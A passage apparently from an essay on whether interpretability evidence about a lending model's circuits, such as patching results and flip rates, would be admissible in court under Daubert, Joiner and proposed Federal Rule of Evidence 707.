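The second claim is much harder to defend. People can test it, and reviewers have accepted many papers that make similar claims. But Lan and colleagues' account suggests that the field has no agreed standards for this work. Scientists widely accept patching as a technique but disagree about how much it proves. The error rate would be the lender's best point. Strictly, a flip rate measures disagreement rather than error. But if only one of Mahale's nine statements can be true, at most 41.1% of the combinations led to it,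 so at least 58.9% led to a false one. The applicant's lawyer could reply that this figure comes from a different model and includes circuits that no careful expert would use.

Even if both sides accepted the circuit, concluding that it represents race would require a further inference. A feature that responds to a postcode, a college and a first name may track race, or it may track income. In *Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. A judge might well admit the experiment but exclude the expert's claim that the circuit represents race, unless further tests supported it.

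The *Daubert* factors are flexible, and the Supreme Court expected cross-examination to deal with much of the weak but admissible evidence. For circuits, the most useful question would probably be how many settings the expert tried. There are thousands of defensible combinations of settings, so each side could search until it found a circuit it liked, and its expert could then describe that circuit truthfully. A judge could reduce this risk by having both experts agree on their settings before either sees a result, much as Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. A court that appoints a single expert, as the Vienna court did in CK's case, avoids the contest between experts but may never learn that other settings would have led to a different account.

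Rule 707, a proposed addition to the federal rules, would apply Rule 702's reliability standard to machine output that a party submits without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same output coming from a witness. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal courts' rulemaking committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule has not taken effect and, on the usual timetable, could not before December 2027.

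The proposal could matter for newer tools that describe circuits in ordinary prose. A lender might submit a paragraph written by a language model, stating that the lender's network refused an applicant because of her debts. Under Rule 707, the lender would have to prove that the method behind the paragraph was reliable, even though no witness had vouched for it.
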